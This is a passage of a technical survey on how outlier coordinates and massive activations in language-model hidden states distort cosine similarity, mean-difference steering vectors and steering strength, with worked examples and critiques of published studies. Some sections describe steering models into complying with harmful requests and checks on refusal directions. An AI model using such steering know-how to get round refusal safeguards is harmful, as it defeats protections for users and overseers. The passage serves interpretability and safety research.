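| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
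| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 15.0% |

In BERT's layer 11, deleting one of 768 coordinates almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar. A coordinate's share of the average cosine can differ from its effect on this similarity ordering. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate supplies three quarters of the average cosine, but deleting it leaves most of the ordering in place, and the ordering breaks down only when the next two are also deleted. The results for deleting five coordinates add little because they match those for three to the last digit in every transformer layer listed, which looks like a copying error.

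XLNet is the extreme case. In its last layer, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two vectors with values of that size would have a cosine of about 0.97 even if their other 767 coordinates were exact opposites.

The dominant coordinates responded strongly to the first position in the text and to periods, which are also where massive activations occur in LLaMA2-7B. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens in other positions. The cosine between two hidden states can therefore depend mostly on whether both tokens came first.

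Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the coordinates that dominate the cosine do not dominate the model's predictions. Zeroing them in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted probabilities, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. Unlike most of the deletions in the previous section, this one zeroed both the coordinate's gain and its added constant, so the coordinate still affected the scale.

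### What standardization and its rivals recover

Timkey and van Schijndel tried standardization and several alternatives. *Top-component removal*, also called all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean vector μ and then removes the hidden state's component along each of the leading principal components p₁ to pₖ:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σⱼ (pⱼ · (x − μ)) pⱼ

They removed seven components, following a rule of thumb of one per hundred coordinates. They also tried subtracting only the mean, and they tried *rank correlation*, which replaces the values in each vector with their ranks before comparing them. An outlier still gets the top or bottom rank, but its distance from the other values has no effect. For the four-coordinate vectors above, rank correlation gives 0.2, while cosine similarity gave 0.89.

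They averaged each word's vectors over hundreds of sentences, then judged each correction by how well the corrected similarities of word pairs agreed with human ratings on four datasets. Standardization worked best, improving on the plain cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often less. Subtracting the mean helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary widely.

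Removing the top components was generally effective, but the result depended on how many were removed. In RoBERTa's last layer, agreement with human ratings was still poor after removing seven components, but better after removing only the first. In GPT-2's last layer, agreement did not improve significantly no matter how many were removed. After correction, late layers agreed with human ratings about as well as middle layers, or better. A few coordinates had apparently been hiding the word meaning that earlier researchers had concluded was lost in late layers.

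Removing components helps cosine similarity only if the model has dominant components and those are the ones removed. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that alternatives to cosine led it by 0.148 on GPT-2 embeddings, and that removing the top ten directions cut the lead to 0.016. With ten random directions removed instead, the lead was 0.21. BGE-large, a model trained to produce text embeddings, had no such dominant directions, and removing its top ten slightly lowered accuracy.

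In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) extended the check of standardization to LLaMA2. They replaced noun compounds such as "eager beaver" with synonyms or random words and compared the representations before and after the swap. In English sentences with little context, LLaMA2's average cosine similarity was 0.955 for synonyms and 0.937 for random words, so it barely distinguished good substitutes from bad ones.

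They then standardized the representations and correlated the new ranking of the synonym cosines with the original ranking. Most correlations across models and settings were above 0.85. For LLaMA2, the correlation was 0.96 on natural English sentences but only 0.65 on the low-context ones. Standardization therefore changed the order considerably in one setting, but He and colleagues compared the new order only with the old one, so we can't tell whether it was better. They also describe the method inconsistently, so it is unclear whether they standardized three coordinates or all of them.

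### An anomaly that disappears after correction

A similarity score that isn't corrected for outlier dimensions can lead to a wrong conclusion about a whole model. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) asked in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each of 10,000 passages. They then compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers arrange the passages similarly. Like cosine similarity, CKA is computed from dot products, so a dominant direction can determine its value.

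They converted the similarities into an "effective depth" and compared it with 2L/(L + 1), the value for a model of L layers whose updates are all unrelated. Fifteen of 16 models fell 20 to 44% below this value. Gemma-3-12B was 17% above it, as though its layers were unusually distinct.

Two corrections each removed the anomaly. Dividing each token's hidden state by its norm before averaging, so that no token could dominate, put Gemma-3-12B 34% below the reference. Removing one principal component per layer put it 31% below. The same normalization moved Llama-3.1-8B, whose first token has a norm about 310 times the usual size, from 24% below to 41% below. OLMo-2-7B, which has no such token, stayed at 41% below.

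Removing one component is not always enough. Removing one took Gemma-3-27B from 8% above the reference to only 3% below it, while removing three took it to 28% below.

### Whitened cosines between reasoning and safety

Standardizing a direction requires only the division by each coordinate's standard deviation, because the mean cancels when one average is subtracted from another. The *whitened cosine* extends this to coordinates that vary together, using the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states:

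cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √((uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v))

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, whitening divides each coordinate's term in the dot product by that coordinate's variance. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports that whitening reduced the average cosine between random vectors to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven embedding models it covers. Whitening is designed to remove this background similarity, so the result doesn't show that the remaining differences are meaningful.

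Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used the whitened cosine to study why two Qwen2.5 models fulfilled more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless reasoning examples. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. They built two mean-difference directions from the models before fine-tuning. The safety direction ran from compliance to refusal on 520 harmful prompts, and the reasoning direction ran from incorrect to correct solutions on four sets of problems.

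The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model. It averaged about −0.13 in both models across the layers that Zhu and colleagues associate with safety decisions. They interpret the negative sign to mean that better reasoning slightly but systematically reduces safety.

That interpretation needs care, because a whitened cosine and a plain one can have opposite signs. Suppose two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and take u = (3, 1) and v = (3, −1). The plain cosine is 0.8 and the whitened cosine is −0.83. Adding u to a hidden state still raises its dot product with v by 8. The plain cosine correctly describes how far a move along one direction carries the state along the other, even with the outlier dimension included, while the whitened cosine describes whether the directions agree after each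 coordinate is divided by its standard deviation.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning shifted hidden states, using the plain dot product of the shift with the safety direction. In the 7B model, the shift was away from safety in every safety-decision layer, by 7.08 on average. In the 3B model, it changed sign from layer to layer and averaged −0.013. The whitened cosines in those layers were nearly the same for both models, so they did not predict this difference.

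The covariance estimate is also weak because it came from 600 hidden states, which can vary in at most 599 directions, while the models have 2,048 and 3,584 coordinates. The researchers added 0.001 to each diagonal entry to make the matrix invertible. In the remaining directions, at least 1,449 in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger, that constant is the entire variance estimate. Whitening gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, so it favors those the sample has no information about. The size of the cosines, which reached −0.75 late in the 7B model, may therefore depend heavily on the constant.

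### Predicting side effects from corrected cosines

If outliers were the main reason cosines mislead, corrected cosines should predict the effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) tested this on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers built mean-difference steering vectors for 67 behaviors, such as giving examples, expressing empathy and refusing borderline requests. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they were built for. The researchers steered with each of these at several strengths, and another language model scored the outputs on all 67 behaviors. They measured a vector's side effect on another behavior as the slope of that behavior's score against steering strength.

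Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. Ong and colleagues then fitted a line to predict the measured side effect from the cosine between the two steering vectors, holding out one behavior at a time. The table gives the held-out R², the share of variance in the side effects that the line predicted. A value of 0 means the cosine predicted side effects no better than guessing the average every time.

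| Cosine used | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.061 | 0.009 | 0.194 |
| Top component removed | 0.056 | 0.231 | 0.029 |
| Whitened | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Whitened, top component removed | 0.003 to 0.005 | 0.032 to 0.034 | 0.026 to 0.032 |

Removing the top component, the one the steering vectors have most in common, turned a useless predictor into a weak one on Gemma-3-12B, destroyed most of the signal on Qwen2.5-7B, and made almost no difference on Gemma-3-4B. This component is not a principal component of the hidden states, so it need not match an outlier dimension. It can also carry real information. A single pattern, the contrast between longer, more elaborate answers and short ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects, and the shared component might well reflect it.

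Whitening was the most consistent correction, but it did slightly worse than the raw cosine on Qwen2.5-7B. No version of the cosine predicted more than 23% of the variance in side effects. Researchers also can't tell in advance which version suits a new model, because choosing one requires measuring the side effects that the cosine was supposed to predict.

Cosine similarity fails partly for a reason unrelated to outliers: it is symmetric, but the side effects of steering often are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. No symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly for such a pair, however well it handles large coordinates.

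Ong and colleagues did better by treating the two behaviors differently. From ordinary, unsteered text they learned a linear map W that predicts a later layer's hidden state from the layer where they steer, and a linear probe r for each behavior at the later layer. The predicted side effect of steering vector v is then

(Wv) · r

On held-out steering vectors, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39 with this method, 0.24 to 0.27 with the whitened cosine, and 0.14 to 0.28 with the raw cosine. Measurement noise would limit a perfect method to between 0.83 and 0.91. The advantage is smaller when only the sign matters: among each method's largest predictions, the new method got 68 to 78% of the signs right and the raw cosine 66 to 75%, a difference within the margin of error.

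Cosine similarity performed worst as a safety check. Researchers sometimes compare a new steering vector with the model's refusal direction and take a low cosine as a sign that the vector won't affect refusal. Across the three models, the correlations between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, none distinguishable from zero. A steering vector nearly at right angles to the refusal direction can still change how often the model refuses.

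## Steering vectors built from mean differences

A mean difference is an estimate that varies with the examples used to compute it. This variation is small in most dimensions, but in an outlier dimension it can be larger than the signal in all the other dimensions combined.

Suppose a coordinate varies from example to example with standard deviation s. Its average over n examples has variance s²/n, and subtracting one average from another adds the two variances. The sampling error in that coordinate of the mean difference is therefore

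s · √(2/n)

The coordinates that vary most collect the most error, whether or not they have anything to do with the concept. Summing the squared errors over all d coordinates gives the approximate cosine between the estimate v̂ and the true difference v:

cos(v̂, v) ≈ ‖v‖ / √(‖v‖² + (2/n)(s₁² + … + s_d²))

Suppose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and the true difference between two class means has a norm of 10, spread over 4,095 ordinary coordinates with standard deviation s = 1. The last coordinate is an outlier with s = 100 and no true difference. With n = 100 examples per class, the estimated difference has a typical error of 0.14 in each ordinary coordinate, and together these errors have a norm of about 9. The outlier's typical error is 14.1, which is larger than the norm of the true difference.

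| Examples per class | Cosine with the outlier | Cosine without it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The outlier raises the number of examples per class needed to reach a cosine of 0.9 from 350 to about 1,200. It also makes the cosine depend heavily on chance error in one coordinate. At n = 100, the cosine is 0.74 if that error is near zero and 0.32 if it is two standard deviations from zero.

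A large coordinate harms the mean difference only if it varies within the sample, because a constant value, even 5,000, cancels in the subtraction. How much it varies depends on which tokens the researcher reads. A massive activation is nearly constant at the tokens that carry it and absent elsewhere, so it varies most in a sample that mixes tokens with and without it. If one hidden state in 100 has a value of 2,600 and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation s is about 259.

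### How much variance one coordinate can hold

The outlier in the example accounts for 71% of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found smaller shares while studying how chat models represent morality and refusal. At tokens that carry the text of a request, coordinate 458 accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and coordinate 788 accounted for 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-3-7B, the largest share was 1.4%. The example's cosine at n = 100 would be 0.58 with the Qwen share and 0.67 with the Llama share.

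In Qwen, the mean differences for two distinct concepts, which Reblitz-Richardson labels "ethics" and "moral", had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90. This is weak evidence that the two directions agree, because the 95th percentile for pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as the hidden states was 0.995. In OLMo, the same percentile was 0.26.

Looking at single coordinates may understate how concentrated the variance is. The *participation ratio* estimates how many directions share the variance. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components. In this test it was 1.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama, so a single direction held nearly all the variance in Qwen and roughly 80% in Llama. Several coordinates presumably rose and fell together, which would happen if the sample included tokens with massive activations. Standardization raised the ratios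 to 39 and 89, respectively. Reblitz-Richardson recommends computing the standard deviations from tokens in matching positions, excluding attention sinks.

The outlier interfered much less at the control tokens between the request and the model's answer, where Reblitz-Richardson read the decision to refuse. In Llama, standardization barely changed the measurements at these tokens. A mean difference read there may need no correction, even if the same model needs a large correction at other tokens. However, the evidence comes from one research program, and very few models were used to compare positions.

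### Paired prompts, centering and the first token

Pairing the examples helps when both members of a pair share whatever drives the outlier. If their values in a coordinate have correlation ρ, the sampling error becomes

s · √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.99 in the outlier coordinate, its error at n = 100 falls from 14.1 to 1.4, and the cosine returns to 0.74.

A common method, *contrastive activation addition*, builds such pairs from multiple-choice questions. The researcher gives the model the same question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and reads the hidden state at the letter. Both states then have nearly the same context, and neither comes from the first token. Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that averaging the paired differences gives exactly the same vector as subtracting the two averages, so the benefit comes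 from matching the prompts rather than from taking differences pair by pair.

Many concepts have no obvious opposite to pair with. What is the opposite of a fantasy story? For such cases, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average over general text. They model a hidden state from the target texts as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

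where f is the direction they want, b is an offset common to all text, and vᵢ is whatever is peculiar to one token. Averaging many states leaves αf + b, with α the average of the αᵢ. The average over general text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves αf. An outlier coordinate with a large typical value is part of b and disappears with it.

One experiment in GPT-2 XL ranked vocabulary words by their dot product with the average hidden state for each of three story genres. Without centering, the top five words were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports, and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centering, the top words for fantasy included "enchanted" and "mystical", and those for sports included "victorious". Centering also improved *function vectors*, which are activations averaged over prompts that demonstrate a task. Researchers add these vectors to a model's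 activations to make it perform the task without examples. At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, centering raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, with most of the gain coming from naming capitals and translating English into French.

Jorgensen and colleagues did not separate outlier coordinates from the rest of the offset. They expected centering to help most where hidden states lie furthest off-center, but how far off-center each layer was did not predict where centering helped. Centering also does not reduce an outlier's variation. A very large background sample removes the error from one of the two averages, but in the example this raises the cosine at n = 100 only from 0.51 to 0.64, provided the signal stays the same size.

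The method is still in use. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the average of the full dataset when matched counterexamples are missing. If a fraction p of that dataset shows the behavior, the result is

μ₊ − (pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋) = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is the ordinary mean difference multiplied by 1 − p, so its direction, including any error in the outlier coordinate, is unchanged.

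Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt introduces a different error, which more data does not remove. The first-token value of 2,600 shifts the average by 130 in a 20-token prompt but by only 104 in a 25-token prompt. If examples with the concept have 20 tokens and those without it have 25, the mean difference gains a component of 26 that reflects only length. Its cosine with a true signal of norm 10 then can't exceed 0.36. Leaving out the first token or matching the prompt lengths removes this error.

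### Principal components follow the variance

Some methods use a principal component of the hidden states or of the paired differences as the steering vector. Im and Li (2025) explain in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that this can miss the concept, because the direction of greatest variance need not be the one in which the two classes differ. If every pair differed by the same vector, the differences would have no variance, and their first principal component would be undefined.

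They also prove that the mean difference is the best constant shift from negative to positive examples, in the sense that it minimizes the average of

‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The theorem restates the fact that a mean minimizes squared error. It applies to the true mean, so it doesn't account for sampling error, and a small squared distance doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as intended.

In the 4,096-coordinate example, the variance of the hidden states is 10,000 along the outlier and 26 along the true difference. The 26 consists of a variance of 1 within each class and 25 from the class averages, which lie 5 on either side of the middle. The first principal component is therefore the outlier coordinate, which is at right angles to the concept. More data makes this worse by moving the estimated component closer to the outlier, whereas it reduces the outlier's error in a mean difference.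 Even a moderate outlier can cause this problem, because with plenty of data any coordinate with s above about 5.1 becomes the first principal component. At n = 100, a coordinate just above that threshold lowers the cosine of the mean difference by only about 0.001.

Im and Li compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors such as corrigibility and wealth-seeking. Average accuracy was 75% with the mean difference, 53% with either kind of principal component, and 57% with a direction from a trained classifier. The steering vectors were not matched in size, since the principal components had length 1 and the largest multiplier was 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. Plots of the corrigibility data suggest that direction was also a problem, because positive and negative examples separated along the mean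 difference but not along the principal components.

Im and Li did not check whether an outlier coordinate was responsible. The answer letter is another plausible cause. If the answer showing the behavior is A in half the questions and B in the other half, the contrast between the letters cancels out in the mean difference but remains a large source of variance.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) weights several principal components of the centered differences by their share of the variance, sums them, and rescales the result to the norm of the mean difference so that the vectors change activations by comparable amounts. But weighting by variance would favor an outlier coordinate, and the rescaled vector would then push activations along it at full strength.

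### Steering only the largest coordinates

So far the large coordinate has been a source of noise. Roh and colleagues take the opposite view with *Critical Dimension Steering*, which keeps the large coordinates of the mean difference and discards the rest. They score coordinate j by averaging its value over the T tokens of a prompt, taking the absolute value, and averaging the result over all prompts and layers:

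scoreⱼ = average of |(h₁ⱼ + … + h_Tⱼ) / T|

The mask keeps the k coordinates with the highest scores in the steering vector and sets the others to zero.

For each of the 57 MMLU subjects, the steering vector v is the average hidden state on questions Gemma-2-2B-IT answered correctly minus the average on questions it answered incorrectly, computed from 50 questions. On 50 other questions per subject, steering with only the selected coordinates of v (the masked vector) raised accuracy by an average of 3.09 points, compared with 1.51 for the whole vector. The masked vector did better in 34 subjects and worse in 5, with 18 ties.

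Roh and colleagues reported each method's best accuracy over all settings in each subject, which favors the masked method because it had more settings. Both methods had ten strengths to choose from, but the masked one also had five values of k, giving it 50 attempts against 10. If every setting were equally good and the results varied independently, the masked method would win five out of six untied subjects, or 32 to 33 out of 39. Neighboring settings give similar results, which reduces this advantage, so the fair benchmark lies somewhere between 50% and 83%. The masked method won 34 of the 39, or 87%. A split this uneven would occur about once in 400,000 tries if each untied subject were a coin flip, but that calculation doesn't account for the masked method's extra attempts.

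Roh and colleagues also report results with k fixed across subjects, which gives both methods ten attempts. The last column below is the probability of a split at least as uneven if a fair coin flip decided which method won each untied subject.

| Coordinates kept | Average gain | Better than whole vector | Worse | Tied | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 | 20 | 16 | 21 | 62% |
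| 200 | 1.61 | 23 | 17 | 17 | 43% |
| 300 | 1.86 | 19 | 12 | 26 | 28% |
| 400 | 1.86 | 18 | 14 | 25 | 60% |
| 500 | 2.07 | 21 | 11 | 25 | 11% |

The mask scores higher in every row, but no difference is much larger than chance could produce, and the rows are not independent because they share questions and whole-vector results. Most of the advantage seems to come from tuning k. The method also scored higher in four other models, by 0.95 to 1.93 points on average. With 50 questions per subject, that is a lead of one question or less, and it may reflect the same tuning.

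Masked steering also applied a smaller push at equal α, because zeroing coordinates shortens a vector and Roh and colleagues did not rescale it. Whole-vector steering lowered formal logic accuracy by 8 points even at its best strength, and a smaller push might have avoided some of that loss.

The same concern applies to their jailbreaking test, in which they steered the model toward complying with 50 harmful requests. The masked vector succeeded on up to 92% and the whole vector on up to 84%, a difference of four requests. Vectors masked to random coordinates stayed below 60%. But a random 500 of the model's 2,304 coordinates would keep only about 47% of the vector's norm, while the largest coordinates probably keep much more. The researchers did try strengths up to 13, which could partly make up for the random masks' smaller norm.

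The score averages over every position, so it includes the first token, the beginning-of-sequence marker. In a 100-token prompt, coordinate 334's extreme value at the marker adds about 20 to its average. Its score on biology questions was 115, so it would rank first even without the marker. Coordinate 535 has a value of 932 at the marker but stayed below 16 at every other token of two sample biology prompts. In a 100-token prompt, the marker alone adds 9.3 to its average. Coordinate 535 ranked sixth, with a score between 17.0 (fifth place) and 11.0 (tenth place), so its rank may be largely due to a token with no biological content.

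The steering vector also averages over tokens, so it can have the length error described above. If correctly answered questions averaged 100 tokens and the others 120, the marker would create a difference of 3.4 in coordinate 334, and the mask would keep it.

With k = 100, about 4% of the coordinates steered nearly as well as all of them, which would be unlikely if large coordinates held only noise. But most of the 100 are not outliers. The hundredth had a score of 1.88, compared with an average of 1.17 over all coordinates. Roh and colleagues did not report steering with only the few extreme coordinates, or with everything except them, which would address the question more directly.

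Noise reduction could also explain part of the gain, because discarding most coordinates also discards their sampling errors. At the model's average accuracy, 50 questions split into about 28 correct and 22 incorrect, so the sampling error is close to that in the 25-example row of the first table.

### Bad examples and random projections

*Robust* estimators of the mean limit the influence of a few bad data points. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested whether these estimators protect steering vectors. The outliers in this study are bad training examples rather than large coordinates. The researchers corrupted up to 40% of the pairs for six behaviors by substituting random text, swapping the labels, or inserting examples of a different behavior. Ordinary mean differences mostly tolerated corruption of 10 to 20%.

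When some of the pairs were corrupted, an estimator by Lee and Valiant often helped. It uses the sample mean to find the central part of the data, gives points outside that part less weight the further away they are, and averages again. With random text in up to 30% of the pairs, its steering vectors worked as well as those from clean data. It was less reliable when the inserted behavior resembled the intended one, and in one case it treated the good examples as the corrupted ones. Most of the other estimators gave almost the same result as the ordinary mean. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the data violate those estimators' assumptions, since hidden states aren't normally distributed and have more coordinates than there are examples.

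Part of the damage is easy to undo without any robust estimator. Swapping the labels of a fraction ε of the pairs changes the expected mean difference to

(1 − 2ε)(μ₊ − μ₋)

Swapping 30% of the labels shortens the mean-difference vector by 60% without changing its direction. Anderson and colleagues kept the steering strength fixed at a value tuned on clean data, and they note that retuning it would remove most of the harm.

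They did not isolate outlier coordinates, and the method probably would not correct for one. The estimator relies on distance to identify bad examples. In the 4,096-coordinate example, a hidden state typically lies about 119 from its class average, and the outlier coordinate alone typically differs by 100. An error that moves an example by a total distance of 10 in the ordinary coordinates therefore barely increases its distance from the average. The estimator should handle a stray massive activation better, because a single value of 2,600 would put its example far from all the others. Standardizing the coordinates first would give the ordinary ones more influence on the distance.

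Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, change the space in which they take the mean difference. They multiply the hidden state by a fixed random matrix A, usually with 8,192 rows, and apply a function σ that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones, for example to 0.7 of their size. They compute the mean difference d from the transformed states, add it there, and reverse both steps:

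h′ = A⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Ah) + αd)

where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which undoes the multiplication by A. Without σ, this would reduce to ordinary steering, h + αv. With σ, the average also reflects differences in spread, so the method can pick up a concept that changes the variance of a feature but not its mean.

On 100 harmful requests, the method raised compliance by 1 to 6 points over an existing mean-difference method in five models. It also raised a truthfulness score by 1.6 to 3.7 points in two models, but the test had about 40 questions, so each question was worth about 2.5 points. In multiple-choice tests on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the method gave the strongest control in 11 of 12 comparisons. Pham and colleagues also tried covariance-adjusted directions, which mostly did worse than plain mean differences.

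They did not examine outlier coordinates either, and a random projection doesn't remove them. Each row of A mixes all the coordinates, so the outlier spreads into every entry of Ah and still accounts for 71% of the variance there in the example. A large, steady outlier could cancel the method's advantage. If it keeps the sign of nearly every entry of Ah constant, σ multiplies each entry by the same factor every time, and the procedure is almost the same as adding v to the hidden state.

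### Predicting which vectors will fail

Steering vectors that work on average can still push some inputs the wrong way. Braun looked for warning signs of this in the training data. The experiments used LLaMA2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. One useful sign was the average cosine between the individual paired differences and the steering vector. Vectors were more reliable when the differences agreed in direction.

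The other sign was how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. Braun projected the training states onto it and computed the *discriminability index*, the distance between the class averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a class:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

Behaviors with a higher d′ were easier to steer. Training prompts in different formats produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so a vector can work without closely matching one particular direction.

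Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviors that no single direction represents well. An outlier coordinate could produce the same symptoms. In the example, d′ is 10 along the true difference. Along the difference estimated from 100 examples per class, the outlier reduces d′ to 0.27 on the training data and 0.07 on new data. With 10,000 examples, the estimate has a cosine of 0.99 with the true difference, but d′ is still only 0.7. A low d′ can therefore come from a slight error in a coordinate with very high variance.

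Braun did not test this explanation. Massive activations are unlikely to be the main cause in that experiment, because LLaMA2-7B does not have them at the answer letter. The model's outlier dimensions could still be the cause.

The distinction matters for choosing a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses Braun's index to reduce the search for good steering settings, because researchers can compute it at every layer from hidden states they already have. If an outlier coordinate starts to vary strongly at some layer, d′ can drop there even though the behavior is represented as well as before. Recomputing the index without that coordinate would show whether the coordinate caused the drop.

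## How hard to push when a few coordinates set the norm

A steering vector gives a direction, but the researcher must still choose how far to push along it. One common rule sets the size of the push to a fraction of the hidden state's norm, such as 10%. This rule works poorly when a single coordinate accounts for almost all of the norm.

In the earlier example of a hidden state with 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of 1,000, the norm is about 1,002, so a push of 10% of the norm has a length of about 100. If that push falls on the ordinary coordinates, it is about 1.6 times their combined norm, which is only 64. The division in RMSNorm doesn't change this ratio, because it shrinks the push and the ordinary coordinates equally. A push of 10% of the ordinary coordinates' norm would have a length of 6.4, which is 0.64% of the full norm.

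Real models reach such ratios. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) examines a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. In layers 1 through 17, the model's largest value at the beginning-of-sequence token is 1,049 to 3,784 times the median.

An outlier in the steering vector causes the opposite error, making the push on the ordinary coordinates too weak. Researchers often scale the vector to length 1 before multiplying it by a strength. In the previous section's example with 100 examples per class, chance error in the outlier coordinate accounted for about half the squared length of the mean difference. After scaling, the push on the ordinary coordinates is only 69% of the nominal strength. The two errors can partly offset each other, but only by luck.

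### Why one strength does not carry over

Norms change with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream. *residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward* reports that the norm in GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model tested, with different patterns even within one model family. A push of the same size may therefore overwhelm an early layer but have little effect on a late one.

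The steering vector's own length varies too. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that adding a raw mean difference at a raw multiplier gives a push whose size depends unpredictably on both the vector and the model. It instead scales the vector to length 1 and multiplies it by a fixed fraction of the layer's norm. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps the multiplier but also reports the push's length relative to the layer's typical norm.

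Such ratios are useful for comparison, but equal ratios don't guarantee equal effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a 2-billion-parameter model in which the norm was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The push was proportional to the norm, so the same coefficients pushed 2.5 times as hard at layer 24. The output became incoherent there, even though the push was the same fraction of the norm at both layers. An outlier coordinate may have grown between the two layers, or the model may be more sensitive to steering near the output.

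*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) scales its pushes by the length of the mean difference instead of the hidden state's norm. In the layers it steers, the norm averages 244 to 391, while the mean differences have lengths of 33 to 59, so a push of one full norm would be about seven times as long as the mean difference. A constant outlier cancels in that difference, which makes its length a safer unit than the norm, although chance error in a varying outlier can still inflate it.

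Pushing harder also brings diminishing returns. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts that the probability of the intended concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength α grows, and its experiments show the same trend. The damage doesn't level off in the same way. As α grows, the added vector comes to dominate the norm just as an outlier does, and the original content disappears from the next layer's input.

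### Four ways to set the push

Let s be the steering vector scaled to length 1. Ordinary steering, the simplest method, adds αs to every token's activation. The researcher tries several values of α and keeps one that changes the model's behavior without ruining the text.

The second method scales the push to a norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm:

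h′ = h + f‖h‖s

The tested fractions f range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the worked example, even a push at f = 0.1 outweighs the ordinary content. Another option is to replace each token's norm ‖h‖ with the norm of a typical token in the layer, so that all tokens get the same push.

The third method adds the push and then restores the original norm:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖

The fourth rotates the hidden state toward s. Let r be the norm of h, c its cosine with s, and u the direction of length 1 along the part of h at right angles to s. Then

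h = r(c·s + √(1 − c²)·u)

To reach a target cosine γ, rotation replaces c:

h′ = r(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·u)

The next table applies these rules to a 20-token prompt. The first token has the hidden state from the example. The other tokens' hidden states have 4,096 coordinates of size 1, so each has a norm of 64. The steering direction is at right angles to every hidden state.

| Rule | Push at an ordinary token | Push at the first token |
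|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength of 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 10% of the token's own norm | 6.4 | 100 |
| 10% of the mean norm | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 10% of the median norm | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Rotation to a cosine of 0.1 | 6.4 | 100 |

Restoring the norm doesn't protect the first token from a large push. After a push of length 100, the token's norm is about 1,007, so restoring the original norm shrinks every coordinate by only 0.5%. The push is still about 1.6 times as long as the token's content outside the few large coordinates.

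The median token norm is a good reference for setting steering strength when a model has massive activations, because a few extreme tokens hardly affect it. It doesn't work for an outlier dimension, which inflates the norm of every token. In that case, the researcher can exclude the coordinate when measuring the norm, without changing it in the running model.

A target cosine can also fail when s has weight on the outlier coordinate. If that weight is 0.3, the hidden state in the example already has a cosine of about 0.3 with s, whatever the other coordinates contain, so rotating to a target of 0.3 would change almost nothing.

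*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes pushes that depend on the dot product ρ = h · s instead of the norm. One version leaves a token alone if ρ is above a boundary m, and otherwise applies

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)s
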